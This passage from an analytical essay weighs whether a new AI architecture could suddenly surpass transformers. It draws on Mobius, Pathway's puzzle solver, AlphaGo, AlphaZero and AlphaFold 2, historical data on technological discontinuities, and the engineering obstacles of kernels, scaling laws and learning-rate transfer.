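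Tworek attributes the transformer's long dominance to the difficulty of trying alternatives. The code for a new architecture was hard to write, and even after a successful small test, a researcher had to get approval for compute and assemble a team. Many ideas were dropped along the way. He expects coding agents to make such trials much easier. Tworek has a financial interest in this view because he has a company to fund, but his account fits the history of diffusion models, which needed little compute and still took researchers five years to get right.

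Some reports in August wrongly connected Tworek with Mobius, a new architecture developed by Shanghai AI Laboratory. The confusion probably arose because *Can Mobius Start a Revolution in Model Architecture?* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Jiqizhixin, opened with Tworek's and Anil's view that the transformer had become the main bottleneck to AGI.

In a normal transformer, each layer stores knowledge in the small network that follows attention, and later layers cannot read that store directly. Mobius puts all the stores into one shared memory that every attention layer can read, and it repeats a few layers several times before producing any words. *Intern-S2-Mobius* (2026), the laboratory's own paper, describes two tests. In the first, the team trained a Mobius model and a transformer from scratch on a trillion tokens each. Both had 7 billion parameters, with about 1 billion active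 per token. Mobius reached the transformer's final MMLU score after 62.6% of the data, a 1.6-fold reduction. The reduction in compute may be smaller, because the shared memory makes each pass less efficient on real chips.

For the second test, the team converted Alibaba's 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and trained it on another trillion tokens. The converted model scored slightly higher than the original on general tests and answered questions nearly four times as fast. Most of the speedup came from shorter reasoning. On one algebra question, it used 516 tokens, compared with the original's 2,364, mostly because it did not repeat its derivation and checks.

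It is unclear how much of this comes from the architecture. The converted model had also received new fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and either can change how long a model reasons. On one set of biology tasks, its score rose from 4 to 51, which looks like the effect of relevant training data. A fair test would give the unmodified Qwen3.5 the same additional training. Mobius, which anyone can download, also keeps full attention in 10 of its 40 attention layers, according to SGLang's *Intern-S2-Mobius*, a guide to running the model.

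### Pathway's small puzzle solver

Pathway, a startup in Palo Alto, has moved further from the transformer. Its 2025 "Dragon Hatchling" architecture draws on ideas from the brain and replaces ordinary attention with a memory that changes as the model reads. In its original paper, the company compared Dragon Hatchling language models of up to a billion parameters with GPT-2. MIT Technology Review's *These startups are chasing the next big thing in LLMs* reported that a later version solved more than 97% of about 250,000 very hard sudoku puzzles, while several leading language models solved none. Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, concedes that an ordinary language model can write a program that solves sudoku.

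The company's newest published model is smaller. In *BDH-CQ*, Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026) tested a 150-million-parameter network on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. Given two attempts per puzzle, it solved 29.5% of the 400 public evaluation puzzles at a computed cost of $0.0007 each. A small OpenAI model, GPT 5.6 Luna on its low setting, scored 34.2% at $0.04 per puzzle, 57 times as much. After OpenAI cut its prices by 80%, the ratio fell to about 11.

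Those ratios compare the cost of running a specialist model, trained on puzzles of this type, with the price of a general model that can also write code and answer legal questions, so they do not measure a gain in training efficiency. Pathway counted only rented hardware, while OpenAI's price also covers its other costs and any profit. The result is still respectable because, unlike some earlier small solvers, the model had not trained on the evaluation puzzles or their examples. However, it learned some rules only narrowly. It could sort five bars by height almost perfectly after seeing shorter examples, but with eight bars it got only 1 of 24 outputs right.

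Outsiders cannot easily check how the design would scale, because the exact update rules and the training recipe are proprietary. Reviewers from New York University and the Polish project Bielik AI reproduced the score without access to the model's parameters, but they also co-wrote the paper. Głowacka (2026), in *Spółka polskich naukowców wyceniona na 500 mln USD*, reported that investors had nevertheless valued the company at $500 million in August. In an interview with Lorica (2026), *What Comes After Transformers?*, Stamirowska still presented the 150-million-parameter model as the company's main evidence in late September.

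### How far the 2026 candidates have to go

Other companies are pursuing more limited changes. Inception uses diffusion to write whole blocks of text at once, and says its Mercury 2 model performs as well as some versions of GPT-4 and runs ten times as fast. The model still contains a transformer. Liquid AI builds networks that are 20% transformer and compares them with rivals four times their size. Subquadratic says its sparse attention rivals leading models on search and coding, but some people in the industry doubt this.

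*Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) tested a design called NESTOR at four sizes. At the largest size, an ordinary transformer with roughly 0.6 billion parameters needed 4.1 times as much compute to match NESTOR, but a mixture-of-experts transformer needed only 1.22 times as much.

| Design | Largest published test | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Mobius, trained from scratch | 7 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | Same knowledge score with 63% of the data |
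| Mobius, converted from Qwen3.5 | 35 billion parameters | Answers nearly 4 times as fast |
| BDH-CQ | 150 million parameters | 11 to 57 times cheaper to run on one type of puzzle |
| NESTOR | Comparable to a 0.6-billion-parameter transformer | 18% less training compute than a mixture of experts |

None of these tests shows anything like a thousandfold saving in training, and they are tiny by current standards. Mobius's run from scratch took about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly an 800,000th of the estimated 5 × 10^27 for the largest runs of late 2026. If its training compute grew tenfold every three months, as it did for reasoning models, the formula gives 1.8 years to catch up with the largest runs. At the transformer's pace of tenfold every nine months, it gives more than nine years, because the largest runs would also keep growing.

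A lab can skip most of this if it converts a trained transformer instead of training a new model from scratch. *Can we change an AI model's architecture without retraining it from scratch?* (Zancato, 2026) describes an Amazon method called priming, which reuses a transformer's parameters in a more efficient architecture for less than 1% of the original training cost. The converted models run up to twice as fast. Manifest AI, a San Francisco startup, has converted an open coding model in a similar way.

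Converting a trained transformer could put a new design into service within weeks, but only if the design is close enough to a transformer to use its parameters. The lab has also already paid to train the transformer, so it gets a model that is cheaper to run but little of the training saving that a better architecture might offer. Conversion could not produce the brain-like learner that Byrnes expects.

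*Two Large-Model Leaders Turn to the Next Architecture* (Jiqizhixin, 2026) reports that Anil thinks a theoretically superior design has no practical value if it cannot run efficiently on real hardware. Core Automation has therefore put its architecture, optimization and systems engineers on the same team, and it does not insist on abandoning the transformer altogether. Anil's efficiency requirement would rule out some of the more exotic proposals.

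## AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaFold 2 as precedents for a jump

New architectures have usually taken years to displace old ones, but a few AI systems outperformed all earlier systems almost immediately. The best known came from Google's AI lab DeepMind: AlphaGo (2015) and its successors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero (both 2017) in board games, and AlphaFold 2 (2020) in biology.

### Networks that guide a search

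In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves, so a program cannot look far ahead by trying them all. From about 2006, the best programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising moves and evaluates each position by playing fast, nearly random games from it to the end. By 2015, these programs had reached strong amateur level, but they beat professionals only with a head start of about four moves.

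AlphaGo added two convolutional networks to the search. The policy network estimates how likely a strong player is to choose each move, and the value network estimates who will win. DeepMind trained the policy network on 30 million positions from human games and improved it through self-play. It then trained the value network on the outcomes of 30 million self-play games. At each step of the search, AlphaGo picks the move with the highest value of:

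Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average result in the search so far, and P is the probability the policy network assigns to the move. N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of visits to this move, and c is a constant. The second term shrinks as n grows, so the search first favors moves with a high P and gradually shifts toward moves with a high Q.

The *AlphaGo tutorial slides* report that the value network trained for one week on 50 GPUs, and describe the network as the first strong method of evaluating Go positions. The policy network took about three more weeks on the same number of GPUs. In total, training took very roughly 2 × 10^20 FLOP.

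AlphaGo, running on a single machine, won all but one of 500 games against the best other Go programs, according to Google's *AlphaGo* (2016). It also beat them after giving them four free moves. A version running on many machines beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and an improved version beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016.

Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* found no genuinely new insight in AlphaGo's algorithms and credited a 20-person team with superb engineering. This understates how new the value network was, but other researchers were close to matching the rest of the design. Facebook researchers had also combined a neural network with tree search, and their program had climbed two or three amateur ranks in a few months.

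### How much of AlphaGo's lead came from hardware

DeepMind tested AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware and rated each version on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Crazy Stone, the best of the older programs, scored about 1,930 on 32 processors. With 48 processors and one GPU, AlphaGo scored about 2,180. Adding seven GPUs raised its score to 2,890, and a version with 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs scored 3,140.

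On roughly comparable hardware, AlphaGo was about 250 points ahead, enough to win four games in five. The other 960 points of its lead required more chips. But older programs could not have used those GPUs in the same way, because they had no large networks to run on them. Most of AlphaGo's lead came from a method that could use existing hardware to play better, much as people who worry about a hardware overhang would expect.

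Higher spending also explains part of AlphaGo's apparent break with the trend, as Christiano argued. Individuals or small teams wrote most earlier Go programs, and computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* notes that an event in November 2014 used two-core laptops.

### Learning from self-play alone

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe a single network that replaces the earlier two and starts from random play. For each move, a search guided by the network produces a better choice than the network would make alone. Training then adjusts the network to predict the search's choice and the winner of the game, which makes the next search stronger. The loss is:

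(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result and v is the predicted one. The list π gives the share of the search's visits that each move received, and p gives the network's own probabilities. The last term keeps the parameters θ small.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero with a deeper network, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, earlier in 2017.

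David Silver, who led the work, told the news agency AFP that algorithms matter much more than computation or data, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*. DeepMind's paper gives good evidence that the architecture mattered. The team trained several networks on the same games. Replacing the plain convolutional design with a residual one, in which each layer adds a correction to its input, gained about 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks gained about 600 more. Together, these gains were as large as AlphaGo's original lead over Crazy Stone.

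But training AlphaGo Zero, which plays only Go, took an enormous amount of compute for the time. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reported a 300,000-fold increase in training compute between those two systems, which implies about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. That is several hundred times what the first AlphaGo needed and 30 times what Byrnes expects researchers to use to train a human-level AI.

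The reduction in compute was in running the program. The version that played Fan Hui used 176 GPUs, while AlphaGo Zero played on four TPUs. A similar reduction in training compute came later, from outside DeepMind. In 2019, David Wu's program KataGo used an improved version of the same method to surpass a leading open copy of AlphaZero after training for 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. Wu estimated that this was a 50-fold reduction in compute. This fits Greenblatt's expectation that a new method needs a lot of compute at first and becomes efficient later, although the improvement took less than two years.

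Human data was useful too. AlphaGo Master had nearly the same architecture and learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games. It was beating top professionals online by January 2017, nine months before DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, and was only about 300 Elo points weaker. This supports Greenblatt's view that developers can mix imitation into a new method and get a strong system early. Go also partly supports Byrnes, because a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture trained only to imitate human games improved faster at first but fell behind the self-play version within a day.

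### AlphaZero in chess and shogi

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied nearly the same algorithm to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. They trained a separate network for each game, using 5,000 TPUs to generate games and 64 newer TPUs to update the network. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the leading chess program, after four hours of training. Generating those four hours of games on a single TPU would have taken more than two years.

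| Game | Training time | Self-play games | Opponent | Result over 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero (3-day version) | 60 wins, 40 losses |

The results imply that AlphaZero led by about 100 Elo points in chess and 400 in shogi. Chess programs had been improving by about 50 points a year, so AlphaZero was roughly two years ahead. This may overstate its lead, because critics objected to Stockfish's settings, and AlphaZero led by only about 50 points in a later 1,000-game match. The larger lead in shogi fits Christiano's argument that jumps are bigger in fields where fewer people have worked.

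AlphaZero went from random play to the top of computer chess in hours, but it was only slightly stronger than the previous best program, because decades of work on the older method had left little room for improvement. Stockfish's developers later added a small neural network to their program and regained the lead.

### AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. Every two years since 1994, researchers in a contest called CASP have tried to predict shapes that laboratories have found but not yet published. The contest's main score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100 and reflects the share of amino acids that a prediction places close to their true positions. Predictions that score around 90 are roughly as accurate as experimental results.

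Most leading methods start by comparing a protein with related proteins in other species, because two positions in the chain that tend to mutate together probably touch in the folded protein. DeepMind's first AlphaFold, which won in 2018, used a convolutional network to estimate the distances between amino acids. A separate procedure then searched for a shape that fitted those distances.

AlphaFold 2's new architecture arranges related protein sequences in a table, with one protein per row, and attention passes information along the rows and down the columns. A second table describes every pair of positions in the protein. The network updates its description of each pair using third positions, because the distances from A to B and from B to C limit the distance from A to C. A final module places the amino acids in space, and the network feeds the result back in several times to refine it.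 All the stages are trained together, so training can adjust every earlier stage to reduce errors in the final shape.

In CASP's hardest category, for proteins with no known relative to use as a template, the best median score was about 40 in 2016. AlphaFold 1 raised it to about 59 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 at CASP14 in 2020. Across all the CASP14 targets, AlphaFold 2's median was 92.4. Its typical error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the runner-up's was 2.8. On the contest's combined measure, which adds up how far each group beat the average, AlphaFold 1 had won by 68 to 48. AlphaFold 2 scored 244, while the runner-up, David Baker's group at the University of Washington, scored 91.

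DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 TPU cores for about 11 days. At 40% utilization, this comes to roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a hundredth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 the same year. Ten H100s could repeat the run in nine days for about $6,000. The many experiments that led to the final design must have cost far more, but DeepMind has not published a total.

Of the DeepMind systems, AlphaFold 2 is the best precedent for a jump that comes from architecture. Many groups could have afforded the final run, and Baker's group came close to its accuracy within about seven months, after hearing an outline of the method. But the gain came from several components rather than a single trick. When DeepMind removed the new components one at a time, accuracy usually fell by only a few points. The 2021 paper lists 19 people as equal contributors, so the two years of work between AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2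 may have amounted to nearly 40 person-years. That is slightly more than the 30 person-years Byrnes allows for going from a visibly promising system to superintelligence.

### How many years each system skipped

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, measures such jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and now reaches 800. The increase equals 100 years of progress at the old rate but took 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

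AI Impacts did not study trends in Go or protein folding, but the same method gives rough figures. Go programs had improved by about one stone a year over three decades, where a stone is the advantage of one free move. AlphaGo's four-stone lead in 2015 put it at least three years ahead of the trend. DeepMind estimated that the version that beat Lee Sedol was three stones stronger than that, and that Master was another three stones stronger. Together, the three versions made ten years of progress at the earlier rate in about 15 months. Matches between related programs tend to exaggerate differences in strength, so the true figure is probably lower.

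| System | Gain over the earlier best | Years ahead of the trend |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, October 2015 | At least 4 stones | At least 3 |
| All versions up to AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | About 10 stones | Up to 9, in three steps |
| AlphaZero in chess | 50 to 100 Elo points | 1 to 2 |
| AlphaFold 2, hardest category | 28 GDT points | 1 to more than 20 |

The range for AlphaFold 2 is wide because it depends on which earlier trend is used for comparison. Scores in the hardest category had risen by perhaps a point a year in the decade before AlphaFold 1. AlphaFold 2's 28-point gain would have taken 28 years at that pace, or about three at the pace AlphaFold 1 set. The difficulty of the proteins also changes from one contest to the next, which makes scores harder to compare.

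AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) provides a base rate for sudden jumps in technology. The researchers searched for technologies that seemed to have jumped, asked others for suggestions and collected data on 38 trends in 21 areas. Twenty trends had at least one discontinuity equal to ten or more years of progress, though many of these were doubtful because the earlier trend was short or noisy. Twelve trends (32%) had a clear discontinuity equal to more than a century of progress, and ten events caused all of them. Because the team deliberately chose promising cases, it treats this share as a loose upper bound for technology in general.

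*A prior for technological discontinuities* used a separate sample of 50 technologies and found 12 big jumps. The author guessed that about four of these, or 8% of the sample, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, and thought even this might be too high.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes ten events that caused large, clear jumps in historical trends, including nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. On average, a trend had such a jump about once in a thousand years. Neither of the two AI trends in the survey, chess ratings and image recognition, had a jump equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition, despite its effect on the field.

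In an older assessment, AI Impacts was not convinced by arguments that AGI is more likely than other technologies to arrive in a jump, but it did not decisively reject them. A century of progress is too high a threshold for AI, because a thousandfold gain in efficiency, worth about six years of algorithmic progress, would not even count as a moderate discontinuity in the survey. So the survey is good evidence against jumps worth a century of progress, but much weaker evidence against the jump that worries Byrnes.

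One pattern in the survey supports his view. Airplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but none broke the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when one could first fly that far without stopping. That plane was about four times as fast as the best ships. A new kind of AI could also improve for years in ways that no important measure captures, then pass the older method by a wide margin once it overcomes one last limitation. Anyone who followed the range and speed of airplanes could have seen the 1919 jump coming.

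### From skilled to superhuman play

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes used AlphaZero as an analogy for the last and most disputed step in his argument. He argued that getting such a system to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it strongly superhuman then takes very little.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports, however, that computer Go as a whole took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman level. That range includes people who have hardly played. Among people who have trained seriously, the gap between an unusually weak player and the best may be only about ten stones, but at a stone a year, programs would still take about a decade to cross it.

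Byrnes replied that today's language models correspond to the old Go programs, while his new paradigm corresponds to AlphaGo and its successors. On that reading, the new method went from professional level to clearly superhuman in 15 months. Greenblatt answered that the analogy then implies a different future from the one Byrnes describes. Language models would already be doing a large share of human work when the new paradigm arrived, and the new system would need a year or two and vast amounts of compute to beat the best people.

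Greenblatt estimated how quickly AlphaGo Zero improved with compute near the top of the human range. In one run, its Elo rating rose from 2,400 to 4,000 between hours 15 and 40. He took 2,400 to be around the level of the thousandth-best human and 4,000 to be somewhat above the best. If 100,000 to a million people play seriously, the system gained about 1.9 standard deviations of human ability from 2.7 times as much compute, or a little over four standard deviations for each tenfold increase.

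Greenblatt, who explains the calculation in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, gives reasons to lower this figure. Ratings within one run can rise misleadingly fast, partly because developers reduce the size of the training steps during the run. The larger final version also seems to have needed more compute to reach the same two ratings. He settled on two to four standard deviations per tenfold increase.

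Greenblatt placed a skilled player 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman player at 7.5, which is 3 standard deviations above the best human. If each tenfold increase in compute adds s standard deviations, going from skilled to strongly superhuman takes 10^(5.5/s) times as much compute.

| Standard deviations per tenfold compute | Additional compute needed | Starting from ten H100s for two weeks |
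|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 times | 240 H100s |
| 3 | 68 times | 680 H100s |
| 2 | 560 times | 5,600 H100s |
| 1.2 | 38,000 times | 380,000 H100s |

Greenblatt rounded the range for Go to between 30 and 300 times. The last row uses his guess for AI in general at around the level of top human experts. That guess is much lower than his figure for Go. He suspects Go would also be closer to one standard deviation if programs could not search ahead during play.

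Whether the last stretch is trivial depends on how much compute it takes to reach skilled human level. If Byrnes is right that ten H100s can train a human-level system, a lab could get 300 times as much compute by using 3,000 chips for the same two weeks. Even the last row would need only about a third of the chips planned for Colossus 2, provided that training could run on so many at once. If reaching skilled human level already takes a million H100s, then 30 times as many would be most of the world's supply, and 300 times as many would be far more than exist. A lab would then have to wait for more chips or better algorithms. If effective compute kept growing fifteenfold a year, as it has recently, a 30- to 300-fold increase would take about 15 months to two years.

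The Go precedent gives Byrnes's claim some support, but only when combined with his low estimate of the brain's compute. Without that estimate, the same numbers imply a transition that takes a year or more.

### What a general system would lack

AlphaZero had a perfect simulator because Silver and colleagues gave it the exact rules, which it used to look ahead, recognize the end of a game and determine the winner. It played 44 million chess games in nine hours, or about 1,400 every second. Nobody can run a business, a medical trial or a negotiation that way. DeepMind's later program MuZero searched without being given the rules, by learning to predict the course of a game, but it still practiced in a fast, exact copy of the game. Search also accounts for much of these programs' strength. Without it, AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating of about 3,050 instead of nearly 5,200.

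A general system would also lack a single clear score. A Go game has a winner, and CASP compares each prediction with the protein's measured shape, so DeepMind could tell within days whether a change had helped. Success at founding a company may take years to judge and depends partly on luck. Mathematics and programming are partial exceptions because software can check many answers, and reasoning models have improved fastest in those fields.

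AlphaFold 2 had no simulator, but it learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had deposited in a public data bank since 1971. At a commonly used estimate of $100,000 per structure, these would cost $17 billion to replace. DeepMind could spend very little on compute because others had already paid for the data. A general system that learned from text would have a comparable supply of existing data, while the learner Byrnes imagines would depend on such data much less. That learner would have to gather its own experience for skills that nobody has recorded.

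These systems were also narrow. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess with AlphaZero's method cannot play Go well. DeepMind needed a new training run for each game and a very different architecture for proteins. Byrnes expects one system to learn new fields by itself, which none of these systems did.

Low prior investment is the condition that a new paradigm could most easily share with these precedents. Individual programmers and university groups had set the earlier records in Go and protein folding, so a well-funded lab could overtake them quickly. Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, which leaves less room for a similar jump within language models. Far less of that money goes to methods unlike the transformer, and one of those could still be as neglected as Go programs were in 2014. However, it would have to outperform language models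 that have already received heavy investment, as AlphaZero had to outperform Stockfish in chess, where its lead was only a year or two.

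## What a new architecture would need besides compute

DeepMind needed more than chips for AlphaFold 2, and so would a company with a new architecture. The company would need code that runs on the chips, settings for a large training run, training data, software for serving the model to customers, and people who understand all of it. Labs have spent nine years developing these tools and skills for the transformer.

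How much would carry over depends on how different the new design is. Hybrids give the best evidence, because their developers changed one part of a transformer and recorded what stopped working. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually clean test by the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, and its partners. They replaced three quarters of the attention layers in the design of the institute's 7-billion-parameter transformer, Olmo 3, with Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, and kept the rest of the training nearly the same.

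### Chips that favor some algorithms

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is deep learning. Most of its methods existed by 1989, but ordinary processors were slow at the large matrix multiplications that deep networks need. GPUs, designed for graphics, turned out to be good at these multiplications. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, by Hooker's account, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

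Chips that suit today's networks could run their successor poorly. Hooker points to the capsule network, an image-recognition design in which groups of artificial neurons vote on how the parts of an object fit together. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. Developing better chips would take time. In 2020, a new chip typically took two to three years to develop and cost $30 million to $80 million. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other hardware. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggested that current hardware might be holding back text diffusion, but Inception's diffusion models run fast on ordinary Nvidia GPUs.

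The hardware lottery probably matters more before a discovery than after it. Researchers test new architectures on GPUs, and they would probably abandon one that ran a hundred times too slowly before they saw its advantages. An architecture that did well in those tests would run at least tolerably on similar chips elsewhere. An algorithm that needed its own chips would create no hardware overhang, because its developers would have to wait years for the first large batch.

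### Code for chips and clusters

A chip reaches full speed only with *kernels*, programs that control in detail how numbers move between its memory and its calculating units. A new architecture could use the good kernels that already exist for matrix multiplication, but it would need new ones for the rest of its work. FlashAttention, a kernel that made some training setups about three times as fast, appeared in 2022, five years after the transformer.

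In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes guessed that such optimizations can eventually make a hasty first program run about 20 times as fast, and that a threefold speedup may still remain to be found after many months of work. A lab that uses several kinds of chips has to repeat part of this work for each kind. Anthropic, for example, uses Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

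Google, Nvidia and others took about three years, from 2018 to 2021, to develop the main ways of splitting a transformer's training across thousands of chips. The simplest gives each chip different examples and averages the resulting changes to the parameters. This would work for any system that learns from averages over many examples. Methods that divide the layers, the matrices within a layer or the text itself depend more on the architecture. An LSTM has to finish one word before it starts the next, so dividing a text between chips does little to speed up training. Gated DeltaNet uses simpler updates that chips can calculate for many words at once.

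Merrill and colleagues point out that, if a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true, an architecture that could solve every problem ordinary computers can solve efficiently could not process long texts in parallel. For a similar reason, a brain-like learner that changed with every experience might be hard to spread over a large cluster.

Transformers tolerate coarse rounding, so engineers can use fast number formats with few bits. Nvidia's H100 supported eight-bit training in 2022, but DeepSeek-V3 didn't show it working in a very large open model until late 2024. Rounding does more damage in a running summary, as MiniMax found with linear attention, because each error affects the next step. Olmo Hybrid's scores dropped sharply until the team either turned off an automatic code optimization or stored the summaries in 32 bits. Storing a few numbers in 32 bits adds little overhead.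 But an H100 does full 32-bit arithmetic about 15 times more slowly than 16-bit, so for a design that needed such precision everywhere, the slowdown would more than cancel a tenfold efficiency gain.

### The wrong rule of 2020

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more training text. The first widely used rule for this came from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. The team, mostly at OpenAI, trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They concluded that the best number of parameters N and the best number of tokens D grow with compute C as follows:

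N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

With ten times as much compute, a developer should therefore make the model more than five times as large but train it on less than twice as much text. So labs put most of their extra compute into larger models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, yet both trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

In March 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind reported in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that model size and training text should grow equally with compute, each with an exponent of about 0.5. They had trained more than 400 models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters. To test the rule, they trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher, but made it a quarter of the size and used more than four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, scored over 7 points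 higher on MMLU and needed much less compute to run.

The old rule wasted little compute at the scales where OpenAI had tested it. The table shows how many times more compute the rule would need to reach the same error as the best split between model size and training text. The lower figures use the corrected 2024 fit of DeepMind's formula, and the higher ones use the original. The last two rows extrapolate far beyond the training runs used for either fit.

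| Training compute | Compute used under the 2020 rule, relative to the best division |
|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | 1.1 to 1.2 times |
| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 2.4 to 3.7 times |
| 3 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3) | 5 to 11 times |
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP (GPT-4) | 20 to 60 times |
| 5 × 10^27 FLOP (estimate for the largest runs of late 2026) | 200 to 800 times |

The higher figure in the second row matches the 3.7-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues attributed to the correction. OpenAI did not strictly follow its own rule when training GPT-3, which by the same formulas used only about 1.6 to 3 times as much compute as necessary.

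In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues traced the mistake with more than 900 training runs. They reproduced OpenAI's approach on a modern collection of web text and got an exponent of 0.84 for model size. OpenAI had not counted the calculations in the model's last layer, which are a large share of the total in small models. Including them lowered the exponent to 0.71. OpenAI had also raised the learning rate slowly over the first 1.6 billion tokens of every run, so small models spent too much of their training warming up. A shorter warmup lowered the exponent to 0.60. Choosing the batch size, learning rate and one other setting separately for each model size lowered it to 0.50.

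DeepMind found the right rule but was wrong about why the old one had failed. It blamed the way OpenAI lowered the learning rate later in training, but correcting that made little difference.

Byrnes suggests that the error lasted two years because it hardly mattered until runs became very large, and because exposing it took many expensive runs. The table supports his first explanation. The second is weaker, because Porian and colleagues recovered the correct exponent from runs of less than 3 × 10^19 FLOP, each of which would take one H100 less than a day. Researchers could have found the error with much less compute if they had suspected those settings.

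A lab with a new architecture and a huge cluster would take a large risk by going straight from a small test to a full-size run, because an equally wrong rule could waste most of a thousandfold gain. Increasing compute gradually and trying several model sizes at each step would probably reveal the problem by 10^22 FLOP. The lab could also run a search like DeepMind's, so a similar mistake need not last two years again. The largest budget in one of DeepMind's main tests was 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and a million H100s at 40% utilization could do the arithmetic for 400 runs of that size in under an hour.

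The best way to divide training compute between parameters and text differs between architectures, so a lab could not simply copy the transformer's ratio. For transformers, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, though developers often use far more to get a small model that is cheap to run. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) found that a modernized LSTM should have more parameters than a transformer trained with the same compute, but use about the same amount of text.

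*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that text diffusion models need two to five times as much text as ordinary language models of the same size, and that size and text should grow at about the same rates as in DeepMind's rule. Two months later, *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) concluded that size should grow faster. OpenAI and DeepMind had disagreed on this question, which is still open for diffusion models.

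### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

The best learning rate usually changes as a model grows, and searching for it at full size can take more compute than the final run. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) described a way to avoid this search using muP ("maximal update parametrization"). Each output of a wider layer is a sum of more numbers, so training steps of the same size change the output more. To compensate, muP adjusts the layers' starting parameters and divides the learning rate of the middle layers by their width. Each step then changes a layer's output by about the same proportion at any width, so a developer can tune the learning rate on a narrow model and use the same base setting for a wide one.

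The method needed changes even for transformers. *u-μP* (2024) reported that it failed in a modern training setup until the researchers removed some adjustable parameters and changed weight decay, which steadily pulls the model's parameters toward zero. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that muP works mainly early in training unless developers also adjust weight decay. muP deals with differences in width, but in the original experiments, settings often transferred poorly between models with different numbers of layers.

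*Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested muP on a transformer, a pure state-space model and five hybrids. The best learning rate stayed the same for all seven designs as width grew fourfold, even though theorists had shown that the state-space layers used in Mamba break the assumptions behind muP. With the special rules theorists had derived for those layers, the best learning rate shifted in every design that contained them. Without either method, the transformer's best learning rate fell tenfold.

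Seo and colleagues attribute part of this success to AdamW, the standard optimizer, which already rescales the update to each parameter. Their largest model had about 1.2 billion parameters, and most of their runs were short, so muP could still fail in a frontier-scale run. A standard check of whether muP is working failed for every method they tried, including the one that worked. Researchers could therefore find out that the old recipe carried over only by running experiments, and this evidence came almost three years after Mamba.

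Companies scaled hybrid models without waiting for the theory. The developers of Falcon-H1, a hybrid with up to 34 billion parameters, tuned 35 separate multipliers, and Nvidia retuned Nemotron-H at each size. This suggests that missing theory makes scaling more expensive but does not stop it. A system with a new learning rule would be harder to scale, because it might use neither AdamW nor the calculations that muP was designed to balance.

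### Training material and post-training

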